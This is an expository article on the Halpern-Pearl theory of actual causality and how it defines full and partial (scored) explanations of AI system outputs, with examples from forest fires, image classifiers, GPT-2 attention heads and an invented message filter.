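# Partial and probabilistic causal explanations of AI system outputs

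## How a neural network is described as a causal model

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in a picture and outputs a label such as "cat". Someone who depends on the label may want to know why the picture got it. A causal explanation identifies facts that caused the output, such as the pixels that show the ears or the activity of certain units inside the network. Nearly every explanation short enough to use is partial. It includes only some of what produced the output, and it holds only in some circumstances.

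For someone else to check the claim that "the ears did it", we need a definition of "cause" that applies to a single event and a description of the network in those terms. The theory of actual causality, which comes from philosophy and computer science, provides both. It deals with what caused one particular outcome, such as one man's cancer or the label given to one image, rather than with general laws such as "smoking causes cancer". *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies the theory to questions like the one about the cat, and the definitions of explanation below follow that paper.

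In one sense, a complete causal account of the network already exists. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the weights, the activation functions and the vectors of numbers passed between layers account for everything a deep learning model does. Researchers can also measure and change each of these quantities exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But a large network reaches its label through millions or billions of multiplications and additions. A printout of them would omit nothing, but it wouldn't show a human reader which ones mattered for the label "cat", so an explanation that people can use has to be selective. A computer can't simply search the printout for the causes either. Chockler and Halpern note that computing causes and explanations exactly is intractable, and that brute force works only for very small images.

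### Models, contexts and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables and equations that give the value of one variable in terms of others. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) gives the standard small example, in which two arsonists each drop a lit match in a dry forest. The variable ML₁ equals 1 if arsonist 1 drops a match and 0 if not, ML₂ does the same for arsonist 2, and FB equals 1 if the forest burns down. The equation for the fire is FB = max(ML₁, ML₂) if either match is enough to burn the forest down, and FB = min(ML₁, ML₂) if both are needed.

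Background (exogenous) variables get their values from outside the model. The forest example has one, U, which represents what the two arsonists intend. The equations determine the values of the internal (endogenous) variables, which here are ML₁, ML₂ and FB. A context is one complete setting of the background variables. The forest has four contexts, u₀₀, u₁₀, u₀₁ and u₁₁, where u₁₀ means that only arsonist 1 intends to start a fire. The theory mostly deals with models that have no feedback loops, and in these the context determines the value of every variable. A model M and a context u together form a causal setting, written (M, u). One example is the either-match forest when both arsonists drop matches.

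An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and overrides its equation. The intervention ML₁ ← 0 removes the first match, whatever arsonist 1 intended. In the forest where either match is enough to start the fire, the equation for FB then reduces to FB = ML₂. An intervention affects only variables that depend on the one it sets, so putting out the fire by hand, FB ← 0, does not change ML₁ or ML₂.

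The notation "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that the statement φ is true in the causal setting (M, u), and "(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ" means that φ would be true there after an intervention that sets X to x. X may stand for several variables.

### What counts as the cause in one case

Courts often use a "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test works in the forest that needs two matches, because removing either one prevents the fire. It fails in the either-match forest, because if one match is removed, the other still burns everything. Neither match passes the test, so the fire seems to have no cause among the things that started it.

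*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives the corrected definition that most work on classifiers now uses. Under this definition, the facts X = x are an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold.

- AC1. X = x and φ are both true in (M, u).
- AC2. There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other internal variables with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.
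- AC3. X is minimal: no strict subset of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that it also allows holding some other variables, the witness set W, at their actual values while changing the candidate cause. If W is empty, AC2 is the plain but-for test. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, "dropped a match and sneezed" would count as a cause of the fire whenever "dropped a match" did.

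In the either-match forest, ML₁ = 1 alone is not an actual cause, because the forest still burns when ML₁ is set to 0 and ML₂ is held at its actual value of 1. The pair ML₁ = 1 ∧ ML₂ = 1 is an actual cause, because setting both variables to 0 prevents the fire and setting only one to 0 does not. Each match is thus part of a cause, whereas in the both-needed forest each match is an actual cause by itself. The definition therefore identifies different causes in the two forests, even though the same events happened in both.

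Unlike the forest example, another stock example needs a witness set. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. But-for reasoning fails again, yet here most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. Halpern adds a variable for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. Billy's rock did not in fact hit. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw has no witness set, because removing it leaves the bottle broken whatever we hold fixed.

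Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions, from 2001 and 2005, allowed witness variables to be set to values they did not actually have. One could then set ML₂ to 0 in the forest example where either match is enough to start the fire, and conclude that the first match is a cause on its own. That sounds more natural, but the same freedom gives odd results in other cases. Halpern's paper discusses Brad Weslake's example of a lamp that lights when at least two of three switches share a position. The switches are at 1, −1 and −1. The older definitions count the switch at 1 as a cause of the light, because it would have mattered if one of the others had been at 1, while the modified definition does not count it. The modified definition is also stricter in general, since anything that is part of a cause under it is a cause under both older versions.

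Because of this history, the word "cause" can be ambiguous. Some authors who use the modified definition call part of a cause "a cause", as *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) does. A reader who sees "pixel 40 is a cause" should therefore check whether changing pixel 40 alone would have changed the output.

Whether something counts as an actual cause also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose we add three variables to the forest example in which either match can start the fire: fire from match 1 only, fire from match 2 only, and fire from both. If we hold "match 2 only" at its actual value of 0 and remove the first match, all three variables are 0 and the forest doesn't burn. The first match is now an actual cause by itself. Halpern defends this result because anyone who includes these variables presumably cares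 how the fire came about. The choice of variables matters for a neural network because it has a great many intermediate variables, and somebody has to decide which to include.

### From causes to explanations

An actual cause is defined for one context. Someone who asks for an explanation usually does not know which context is real, or wants an answer that covers more than one. So an explanation is defined relative to the set K of contexts that the person treats as possible.

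Explanations are defined in terms of sufficient causes. The facts X = x are a sufficient cause of φ in a causal setting if (1) they and φ are both true there, (2) at least one of the facts is part of an actual cause of φ there, (3) setting X to x would produce φ in every context of the model, and (4) no smaller set of the facts meets these conditions. Chockler and Halpern show with an example that the third condition does not make the second redundant. Suppose A copies B, and C occurs whenever A or B equals 1. Setting A to 1 always produces C, so A = 1 meets the third condition. But when all three variables equal 1, it fails the second, because B alone is the actual cause of C. Turning B off also turns A off and prevents C, whereas C still occurs if only A is turned off.

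A full explanation applies the same conditions across K. In words: wherever in K the stated facts and the outcome occur together, some stated fact is part of an actual cause of the outcome; setting the facts produces the outcome throughout K; nothing in the list is superfluous; and K contains at least one context in which the facts and the outcome are both true. In symbols, Chockler and Halpern define X = x as an explanation of φ relative to K if:

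- EX1(a), necessity. For every u in K with (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ, there is a conjunct Xᵢ = xᵢ of X = x and a (possibly empty) conjunction Y = y such that Xᵢ = xᵢ ∧ Y = y is an actual cause of φ in (M, u).
- EX1(b), sufficiency. (M, u′) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every u′ in K.
- EX2, minimality. No strict subset of X meets EX1.
- EX3, possibility. (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ for some u in K.

In the forest-fire example, what counts as a full explanation depends on K. Suppose the context also determines how dry the wood is, so that the fire needs one match on some days and two on others. If K contains only the four one-match contexts, "arsonist 1 dropped a match" is a full explanation of the fire, and so, separately, is "arsonist 2 dropped a match". If K contains only the four two-match contexts, or all eight contexts, the full explanation is that both dropped a match. With all eight, arsonist 1's match alone fails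 EX1(b), because setting ML₁ to 1 does not start a fire in the two contexts where the fire needs two matches and arsonist 2 drops none. It does start one in the other six, so arsonist 1's match is a candidate for a partial explanation, one that meets the conditions only with some probability.

Minimality is easy to misjudge when the list of contexts is short. Chockler and Halpern give an example with three arsonists and three contexts. In the first context, one match is enough to start a fire, and arsonists 1 and 2 drop theirs. In the second, one match is enough, and all three arsonists drop theirs. In the third, two matches are needed, and arsonists 1 and 3 drop theirs. Chockler and Halpern present the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 together as a sufficient cause in the first two contexts. But the pair is not minimal, because arsonist 1's match already guarantees a fire in all three contexts,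 with arsonist 3 supplying the second match in the third. Adding a fourth context, in which two matches are needed and nobody drops any, would fix the example.

EX1(a) also deliberately uses the wording "part of an actual cause". In 2021, Mothilal and colleagues had proposed a stricter rule, that some subset of the explanation be a whole actual cause in each context. In the forest example where either match is enough to start the fire, that rule excludes "arsonist 1 dropped a match", because when both arsonists drop matches, only the two matches together are an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern object that the same would happen with image labels. A cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", as may its tail and hind paws, or its front paws and fur. Each of these sets is an acceptable explanation, but the stricter rule would accept only all three together.

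These conditions date from 2016. Halpern and Pearl's older definition of explanation uses a different notion of cause, and it also differs in other ways. It limits K to contexts in which the outcome occurs, has no clause like EX1(b) about what would follow if one set the facts by intervention, and requires K to include a context in which the stated facts are false, so that the explanation is news. Suppose a forest fire needed two matches, and only the two arsonists could have lit it. Anyone who knows this knows that both did it, so K shrinks to a single context and, under the older definition, nothing remains to explain. The 2016 definition doesn't require the explanation to be news, so it accepts "arsonist 1 dropped a match" relative to the same K. The older definition suits a person asking to learn something, while the newer one suits a check of whether stated facts really do produce an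 output. From here on, "actual cause" and "full explanation" have their later meanings unless a sentence names the older ones.

### The network as a black box

In the simplest causal model of a classifier, background variables determine the pixels, and the pixels determine the output O. The single equation for O contains all the weights. Chockler and Halpern, who take this set-up from Mothilal and colleagues, state its assumptions: the pixels do not influence one another, every combination of pixel values occurs in some context, and the output is a single label that the pixels fix completely. A context then amounts to an image, and K to a set of images.

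Under these assumptions, if K contains every possible image and the classifier does not give them all the same label, a minimal set of pixels that suffices for the label automatically meets the necessity condition. Suppose the ear pixels are such a set for the label "cat". In any picture where they have their stated values, there is a smallest set of pixels whose change would lose the label, and this set is an actual cause. It must include at least one ear pixel, because otherwise the altered picture would still contain the ears and, since the ears suffice in every picture, would still be labeled "cat". This argument requires the altered picture to be in K, so with a narrower K, necessity must be checked separately.

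Chockler and Halpern say that it is not reasonable in general to treat pixels as independent, since a group of pixels that shows a cat's ear makes it likely that the pixels below show an eye. This dependence comes from how pictures arise, and editing the ear in an image file leaves the eye unchanged. The assumption therefore does little harm when the question is what the network does with a given input. It matters when the question is also about how the input arose, or when one input feature affects another, as income affects the size of a loan. Their example is a pair of pixels in which switching on the first disables the second. It has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy example, and but-for tests on the pixels fail in the same way. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies the modified definition to inputs of this kind.

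The black-box model only requires the ability to run the network on altered inputs, without access to its internals. This is why it can be used for commercial systems, and why methods that search for small sufficient sets of pixels rely on it. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025), for example, builds on the same definitions. The black-box model can establish that the ears were enough for "cat", but not how the network got from the ears to "cat". Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same explanations, even if they compute those outputs differently.

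### The network with its activations

A causal model of a network's internal computation needs variables for that computation. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network with two hidden layers as three equations: H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). The input X is the background variable. The internal variables are the output Y and the hidden activations H₁ and H₂, which are the numbers the middle layers compute. The network has no internal randomness, so an input and an intervention together determine everything else. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) applies the same translation to each neuron, using the weights, biases and activation functions to define the equations.

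Researchers can intervene on this model by setting a single neuron in H₂ to zero, or by copying an activation from a run on one input into a run on another (activation patching). Asiaee also counts replacing a group of units' computation with a simpler function as a "soft" intervention, which changes an equation without fixing a value. The input X cannot be a cause in this model, because it is background and only internal variables can be causes. To name both pixels and neurons as causes, one has to include the input features as internal variables, as Geiger and colleagues do with separate classes of input, intermediate and output variables.

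*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that but-for tests on neural networks, which disable one component at a time, systematically miss redundant causes. For example, if two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum activation, disabling either one changes little, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that neither is a cause. The forest fire that either match would have started has the same structure. Mueller distinguishes this from cases like Suzy and Billy's, where one component's activity keeps a backup inactive. Mueller notes that researchers had already documented backups in language models but had not yet shown a clear case of simultaneous redundancy.

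GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has a well-studied backup mechanism. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three of its attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another, help write the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the model's preference for the right name as the difference between its score and the wrong name's score, which averaged 2.57. Removing the three heads lowered this difference only to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers removed the three heads again and froze the backups at the outputs they had in the intact network, the difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.7.

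AC2 permits freezing the backup heads as the witness set. Whether the three heads count as a cause still depends on the exact explanandum, the fact to be explained. This example treats the averages as if they came from one prompt. If the explanandum is "the model prefers Mary", this witness set does not make the heads a cause, because a margin of 1.7 is still a preference. If it is "the margin is at least 2", AC2 holds with the backups frozen, though the same removal fails the but-for test when the backups are free to respond. AC3 would then require checking that no smaller subset of the three heads would suffice. People who report that some component "causes" a behaviour often don't state the witness set or the explanandum.

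The internal model can therefore support claims about how an output came about, which the black box cannot. However, there may be more than one valid explanation. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that accounts for a given behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues in which several circuits reproduced a behaviour without error and the number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the model. The variables may also mean nothing to a reader. "Unit 212 was at 0.8" can be an actual cause of an output without helping anyone understand it. In both the internal and black-box models, the weights are part of the equations, so neither has a variable for the training data. Explaining why the network learned to treat ears as a sign of a cat requires a different causal model, one of the training process.

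## Stating a partial explanation and computing its score

Few short explanations hold in every context in K. "Arsonist 1 dropped a match" fails in two of the forest's eight contexts, but it is still useful. We can measure how useful by giving each context a probability and adding up the probabilities of the contexts in which the explanation works. Halpern and Pearl's original proposal gives a single number, which they call goodness, while Halpern's 2016 revision gives two, one for necessity and one for sufficiency.

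### Goodness as a single number

Halpern and Pearl take their main example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Someone sees that Victoria has a tan and wants to know why. She has a tan if she went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny there, or if she went to a tanning salon. Five of the eight combinations of these three facts give her a tan. Those five make up K, because the older definition of explanation allows only contexts in which the outcome occurs.

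"She went to the Canary Islands" is not a complete explanation of the tan, although most people would accept it as an answer. In one of the five contexts, she went to the islands but the weather was bad and she got her tan at the salon, so the holiday did not cause it. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" is a cause of the tan in every context where it is true. Halpern and Pearl call this the only complete explanation, but the salon visit also meets their conditions, and it is a cause of the tan in every context where it took place.

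To find the goodness of the holiday by itself, start from K and delete every context in which the stated facts are true but are not a cause of the outcome. The remaining set, K′, is the largest part of K relative to which the facts are an explanation in the full sense. The goodness of X = x as a partial explanation is then

goodness = Pr(K′ | X = x).

In words, the goodness is the probability that the stated facts are a cause of the outcome, given that both the facts and the outcome are true. (The formula doesn't include the outcome as a separate condition because the outcome holds throughout K.) If the probability of sun in the islands is 0.9 given Victoria's holiday and her tan, then the holiday is a partial explanation of the tan with goodness 0.9. A full explanation has goodness 1.

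Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, write the same quantity as a fraction. The denominator is the total probability of the contexts in K where the stated facts are true, and the numerator includes only those where the facts are also a cause. If the fraction is at least α, they call the facts an α-partial explanation. They also call this fraction "explanatory power", a name Halpern and Pearl give to something else.

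They also use an earlier definition of cause, which changes the answer for Victoria. In the context with bad weather and a salon visit, their definition lets us imagine sun in the islands and no salon visit. Whether she has a tan then depends on the holiday, so the holiday counts as a cause even though the islands were in fact cloudy. Its goodness becomes 1 instead of 0.9. Halpern and Pearl's version also requires that the holiday still produce the tan if we make only some of the imagined changes. The holiday fails this test because Victoria stays pale if we remove the salon visit but leave the clouds. Two people can thus apply the same formula to the same facts and report different scores, so a score should come with the definition of cause used to compute it.

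### Events that have no full explanation

Adding the weather turns Victoria's holiday into a full explanation of her tan. But an explanation may name only internal variables, so it can't mention the weather or the salon if the modeller leaves both in the background. The holiday is then still a partial explanation, but the tan has no full one. Halpern and Pearl call such an event inexplicable.

Their other example is a television that has sound but no picture. The variable T is 1 if the picture tube works and 0 if it is broken, and P is 1 if there is a picture and 0 if there is not. There are two background variables: U₀ determines T, and U₁ represents mysterious other faults. If U₁ = 0, the picture depends only on the tube, so P = T. If U₁ = 1, there is no picture even if the tube works.

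The picture is missing in three contexts:

- The tube is broken and nothing else is wrong (U₀ = 0, U₁ = 0). A working tube would restore the picture, so T = 0 is a cause.
- The tube is broken and there is a mysterious fault (U₀ = 0, U₁ = 1). A working tube would change nothing, so T = 0 is not a cause.
- The tube works and there is a mysterious fault (U₀ = 1, U₁ = 1). Here T = 0 is false.

Halpern and Pearl's labels for these contexts contain mistakes, but their equations make clear which context is meant. Because of the double fault, "the tube is broken" is not a full explanation. There is no other candidate, because the missing picture can't explain itself. If a mysterious fault accompanies a broken tube 10% of the time, the broken tube is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9.

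Suppose we add an internal variable I that equals 1 whenever the mysterious fault is present. I = 1 is then a full explanation of the missing picture. The broken tube also becomes a full explanation, because setting I to 0 in the double-fault context shows that the picture depends on the tube. The goodness of the broken tube rises from 0.9 to 1, even though the new variable adds no knowledge of how televisions work. Halpern and Pearl compare this to the way people introduced gods to account for inexplicable events, and to the way medicine names a cluster of symptoms so that the name can serve as an explanation.

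People who explain AI systems can do the same thing by accident. If someone attributes a strange label to "confusion" in the network, and defines confusion as whatever produces strange labels, the explanation may get a perfect score and still be empty. A new variable is worth adding only if someone can measure or change it independently of the output. Inexplicable outputs can arise for a chatbot whose replies also depend on random draws or hidden instructions, if the model of the chatbot treats these as background variables. The black-box model of an image classifier avoids this problem because every pixel is an internal variable and the pixels determine the label.

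### Probability, goodness and explanatory power

An explanation can have high goodness and still be nearly useless. Suppose a forest burned down, and there was oxygen in the air in every context except a very unlikely one, where some other gas fed the fire. "There was oxygen" has goodness close to 1, because it is almost certainly true and the fire depended on it in nearly every context, but it isn't what people want to know when they ask about a forest fire.

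Halpern and Pearl therefore separate goodness from two other quantities. The probability of the explanation, Pr(X = x), is the chance that the stated facts are true given that the outcome occurred. Explanatory power is how much learning those facts beforehand would have raised the expectation of the outcome. It is low for oxygen, since learning that the air contained oxygen would hardly have raised the expectation of a fire, and high for an arsonist with a match.

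Halpern and Pearl measure explanatory power using Pr⁻, the probabilities from before the outcome was known, which also cover contexts in which the outcome doesn't happen. Explanatory power is Pr⁻(K′ | X = x), the probability that the stated facts, if true, would cause the outcome.

Gärdenfors had proposed a simpler measure, the probability of the outcome given the stated facts, Pr⁻(φ | X = x), minus its probability without conditioning on them, Pr⁻(φ). Halpern and Pearl leave out the subtraction because it makes no difference when comparing two explanations of the same outcome. They object that the measure confuses correlation with causation. Rain is much more likely given a falling barometer, so by Gärdenfors's measure the barometer explains the rain very well. But forcing the needle up would not stop the rain. The barometer isn't a cause of the rain in any context, so its explanatory power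 under their definition is 0.

Many image features are correlated with a classifier's label without causing it. Suppose that most photos of cats also show a sofa, and that a classifier ignores sofas. "There is a sofa in the picture" would score well on Gärdenfors's measure as an explanation of the label "cat", but it would have no explanatory power.

Gärdenfors's measure also rewards padding. "A comet passed and the forest burned down" gets the highest possible score as an explanation of the fire because it makes the fire certain. Halpern and Pearl's minimality condition rules out this explanation.

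If the current probabilities come from updating Pr⁻ on the outcome, a simple equation connects the two measures:

explanatory power = goodness × Pr⁻(φ | X = x).

The barometer has a goodness of 0 and a high value for the last term. Oxygen has a goodness near 1 and a low value for the last term. For a full explanation, goodness is 1 and the two measures of power agree.

An explanation that scores higher on one of the three quantities tends to score lower on another. "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" has higher goodness and explanatory power than "she went to the Canary Islands", but it is less likely to be true because it asserts more. Many AI researchers had looked for the most probable explanation given the evidence, an approach called maximum a posteriori (MAP). Halpern and Pearl object that MAP ignores explanatory power, so it ranks a fact like the presence of oxygen highly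 even though that fact explains little.

### The two-part score

The original goodness measure depends only on contexts where the outcome occurred, so it can't show how often the stated facts would fail to produce the outcome. A person checking a classifier usually wants to know this, and the 2016 revision measures it with a separate number. As Chockler and Halpern state it, X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) relative to K if three conditions hold.

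- EX1′. Among the contexts in K where X = x and φ are both true, the probability that some stated fact is part of an actual cause of φ is at least α. The probability that setting X to x produces φ, taken over all of K, is at least β.
- EX2′. No strict subset of the stated facts meets both bounds.
- EX3′. X = x and φ are true together in at least one context in K.

EX1′ requires α ≤ Pr(K(X = x, φ, SC2) | X = x ∧ φ) and β ≤ Pr([X ← x]φ), where SC2 stands for "some stated fact is part of an actual cause". Here α and β are minimum thresholds. It is more informative to report the two probabilities themselves, the first as the necessity score and the second as the sufficiency score. These scores differ from Pearl's "probability of necessity" and "probability of sufficiency", which come up later with the search for sufficient input features.

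If all eight contexts in the forest example are equally likely, "arsonist 1 dropped a match" has a sufficiency score of 6/8, or 0.75. Its necessity score is 1, because whenever he drops a match and the forest burns, his match is part of a cause. In the television example, a broken tube always prevents a picture, so its sufficiency score is 1, but the double fault lowers its necessity score to 0.9. A single score would not distinguish a fact that sometimes fails to produce the outcome from one that sometimes plays no part in causing it.

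The sufficiency score uses an intervention, whereas Gärdenfors's measure uses an observation. Setting a barometer's needle low doesn't change the chance of rain, so the barometer's sufficiency score equals the ordinary probability of rain, which could be high in a rainy place. Its necessity score is 0, which shows that the needle doesn't cause the rain.

A fact can therefore have a high sufficiency score even when it does nothing to produce the output. Chockler and Halpern give an example with independent pixels. An image has one special pixel and an even number of other pixels, each with the value 0 or 1. The classifier outputs the label 0 if a positive, even number of the other pixels are 0, or if none of them is 0 and the special pixel is 0. The number of 0s among the other pixels is even (possibly zero) with probability 0.9, and the special pixel is 0 with probability 0.5. Setting the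 special pixel to 0 therefore produces the label 0 with probability 0.9.

The special pixel matters only when all the other pixels are 1. In every other image with this label, flipping any single ordinary pixel changes the label, but flipping the special pixel doesn't. With ten ordinary pixels and all even patterns equally likely, the special pixel's necessity score is 1/512. The label has a probability of about 0.899 without intervention, so setting the special pixel adds less than 0.001. For full explanations relative to all images, sufficiency implied necessity. Chockler and Halpern point out that this implication has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations, because the contexts that satisfy one half of EX1′ need not satisfy the other.

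The example also suggests reporting the ordinary probability of the output next to the sufficiency score as a precaution. Subtracting that probability, as Gärdenfors does, makes no difference when comparing explanations of the same output, but it matters when judging a single explanation.

### A worked example: the message filter

An invented filter illustrates the arithmetic. It flags any message that either contains a link (A = 1) and comes from an unknown sender (B = 1), or contains a banned word (C = 1). The equation for the flag is F = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, which has the same structure as Victoria's tan. Half of all messages contain a link, 80% come from unknown senders and 10% contain a banned word, and the three are independent. K consists of all eight combinations of A, B and C.

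The filter has flagged a message, and the proposed explanation is "it contains a link", or A = 1.

| A (link) | B (unknown sender) | C (banned word) | Probability | Flagged? | Is A = 1 part of a cause? | Flagged if we set A to 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | no | – | no |
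| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.04 | yes | – | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | no | – | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | yes | – | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | no | – | no |

The sufficiency score comes from the last column. If we put a link into every message, the filter flags all except those from a known sender with no banned word. The probabilities of the six contexts marked "yes" add up to β = 0.82. Without the intervention, the filter flags 46% of messages, so adding the link raises the share by 36 percentage points.

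For the necessity score, we need the three contexts in which the message has a link and the filter flags it. If the sender is unknown and there is no banned word, removing the link prevents the flag, so the link is a cause by itself. If all three features are present, no single change prevents the flag. Removing both the link and the banned word does, and neither removal is enough alone, so the link is part of a cause. If the sender is known and there is a banned word, the word alone is the cause and the link is irrelevant. The necessity score is therefore

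α = (0.04 + 0.36) / (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.01) = 0.40 / 0.41 = 0.976.

Explanatory power has the same numerator, but its denominator is the probability that a message contains a link, whether or not it is flagged. This gives 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Gärdenfors's measure, before the subtraction, is 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82. The difference of 0.02 comes from messages that contain a link but that the filter flags only for a banned word. The value 0.82 equals β here because the three features are independent, so adding a link and observing one have the same effect on the chance of a flag. Dividing 0.80 by 0.82 gives 0.976 again, as the equation connecting goodness and power requires. Halpern and Pearl's original goodness is also 0.976 here, although it can differ from the necessity score where the older and newer definitions of cause disagree.

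The same steps give the scores of the other candidates.

| Explanation | Probability, given a flag | Necessity (α) | Sufficiency (β) | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link (A = 1) | 0.89 | 0.976 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Unknown sender (B = 1) | 0.96 | 0.909 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Link and unknown sender | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banned word (C = 1) | 0.22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most probable explanation, the unknown sender, has the least explanatory power. Unknown senders are so common that most flagged messages have one, but an unknown sender alone doesn't get a message flagged. The banned word has perfect scores but is rarely present. A method that reported only the most probable explanation would pick the unknown sender. One that used only α and β couldn't choose between the banned word and the combination of link and unknown sender.

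Suppose we set the thresholds at (0.9, 0.8). The link passes both. The link and unknown sender together also pass, but EX2′ excludes this combination because its strict subset, the link alone, already meets both thresholds. So the partial explanation is "it contains a link". The banned word also passes, as a separate explanation. At thresholds of (1, 1), the link fails and the combination of link and unknown sender replaces it. Raising only the second threshold, from 0.80 to 0.83, has the same effect. A different mix of messages would also change the scores, even if the filter stayed the same.

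A usable statement of the result must include the rule, the contexts and their weights, because readers can't check the two scores without them. The full statement here is "For the rule F = (A ∧ B) ∨ C and all eight kinds of message, weighted as above, 'the message contains a link' is a partial explanation of the flag, with necessity 0.976 and sufficiency 0.82."

The scores also don't show what caused the flag on a particular message. Halpern and Pearl's definition refers only to what the person considers possible, though they note that one can also require the explanation to be true in the actual context. Even a true explanation can fail to identify a cause. If the flagged message has a link, a known sender and a banned word, "it contains a link" is true and has a necessity score of 0.976, but the link had nothing to do with the flag. About one in 41 flagged messages with a link is of this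 kind. The actual input to an AI system is usually available, so it is worth checking whether the stated facts are part of a cause for that input before quoting an average over others.

### Objections to the conditions behind the score

Even a perfect score can depend on a factor that the explanation doesn't mention. Borner (2023), in *Causal Explanations*, gives an example with the same structure as the filter. A forest burns if lightning strikes, or if an arsonist drops a match and pours benzine. The person asking knows that lightning struck and that no arsonist drops a match without pouring benzine. Relative to the three contexts that remain, "the arsonist dropped a match" is a full explanation under the 2016 definition. But a match without benzine can't start a fire in this forest, so setting the match variable to 1 is followed by a fire in every context only because lightning guarantees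 one. The problem is again visible in the ordinary probability of the outcome, which is already 1 before anyone drops a match.

One might defend the result by saying that the person can infer from the match that the arsonist used benzine. Borner replies that the definition doesn't follow this principle consistently. If we add two contexts without lightning, one in which the arsonist uses both match and benzine and one in which he does nothing, the person can still make this inference, but the match is no longer an explanation.

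Borner also returns to Suzy and Billy, this time supposing that Suzy may be drunk, in which case she misses. "Suzy and Billy both threw" counts as a full explanation of the broken bottle. In contexts where both threw, Suzy's throw was the cause if she was sober, and Billy's was if she was drunk. The necessity condition requires only that some stated fact be part of a cause, and it can be a different fact each time. Someone given this explanation still doesn't know who broke the bottle. Likewise, a necessity score of 1 for a list of input features doesn't mean that every feature mattered in every case, or even in most.

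The minimality condition has drawn objections too. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, describe a man whose milk has disappeared and who knows that at least one of two roommates drank it. In fact, both did. Naming either one is a full explanation under Halpern and Pearl's conditions, so minimality rules out naming both, even though the man needs both names to stop the thefts. They argue that brevity should come from the ordinary pressures of conversation rather than from the definition. The filter example supports this view. At thresholds of (0.9, 0.8), EX2′ excludes "a link and an unknown sender", which has perfect scores and is only slightly less likely to be true than "a link". Someone writing explanations for users could reasonably report it anyway.

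Harding and colleagues also doubt that "partial" is the right description of an answer like Victoria's holiday. In their version, Alice has a tan and says "I was just in Rome!" A listener who knows what causes tans and takes her to be naming a cause can infer that it was sunny there, because otherwise the trip wouldn't have been a cause. The same kind of inference applies to the filter. Someone who knows the rule and hears "the filter flagged it because it contains a link" can conclude that the sender was unknown, since B = 1 in both contexts where the link is part of a cause. The short explanation conveys as much as the long one to someone who knows the rule, but people who ask why an AI system did something usually don't know it.

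Their more general complaint concerns those people. A house with a thatched roof burns down after a drought. Bob knows both facts but doesn't know whether thatch, drought or both together can lead to a fire. If only the thatch mattered, the natural answer is "because the roof was thatched". But Bob considers it possible that only the drought mattered, so this answer is at best partial under Halpern and Pearl's conditions. Under those conditions, an answer that mentions the drought would be better, even though the drought had no effect. A loan applicant is in Bob's position because she knows her income and age but not which of them the system uses.

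Halpern and Pearl also have a more general definition, in which an explanation can include a statement about the equations as well as facts about the case. Harding and colleagues object that this statement need not have anything to do with the outcome. In *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, Halpern (2025) lets K contain pairs of a model and a context, so that the two scores can also average over different possible equations. For an AI system, a low score could then mean either that the feature matters only for some inputs or that the person asking doesn't know how the system works. Anyone who can run the system is better off keeping the model fixed, so that the score describes the system's behaviour and not their own uncertainty about it.

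### What the definitions leave open

None of these definitions permits an explanation of the form "A or B". Halpern and Pearl exclude such explanations for technical reasons. Their original conditions require that an explanation not be known in advance, so a list of all possible causes of a fire joined by "or" would fail, because one of them certainly occurred. But a list of all the causes except one would pass, and they find that distinction artificial. They also see no reasonable way to restate minimality for such lists.

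They suggest adding a variable for the alternative itself, such as "at least one arsonist dropped a match". For an image classifier, the variable could be "the ears or the tail are visible". Unlike the name for the television's mysterious fault, this variable is defined by things anyone can check. However, someone has to think of it beforehand, and a search over single pixels will not find it.

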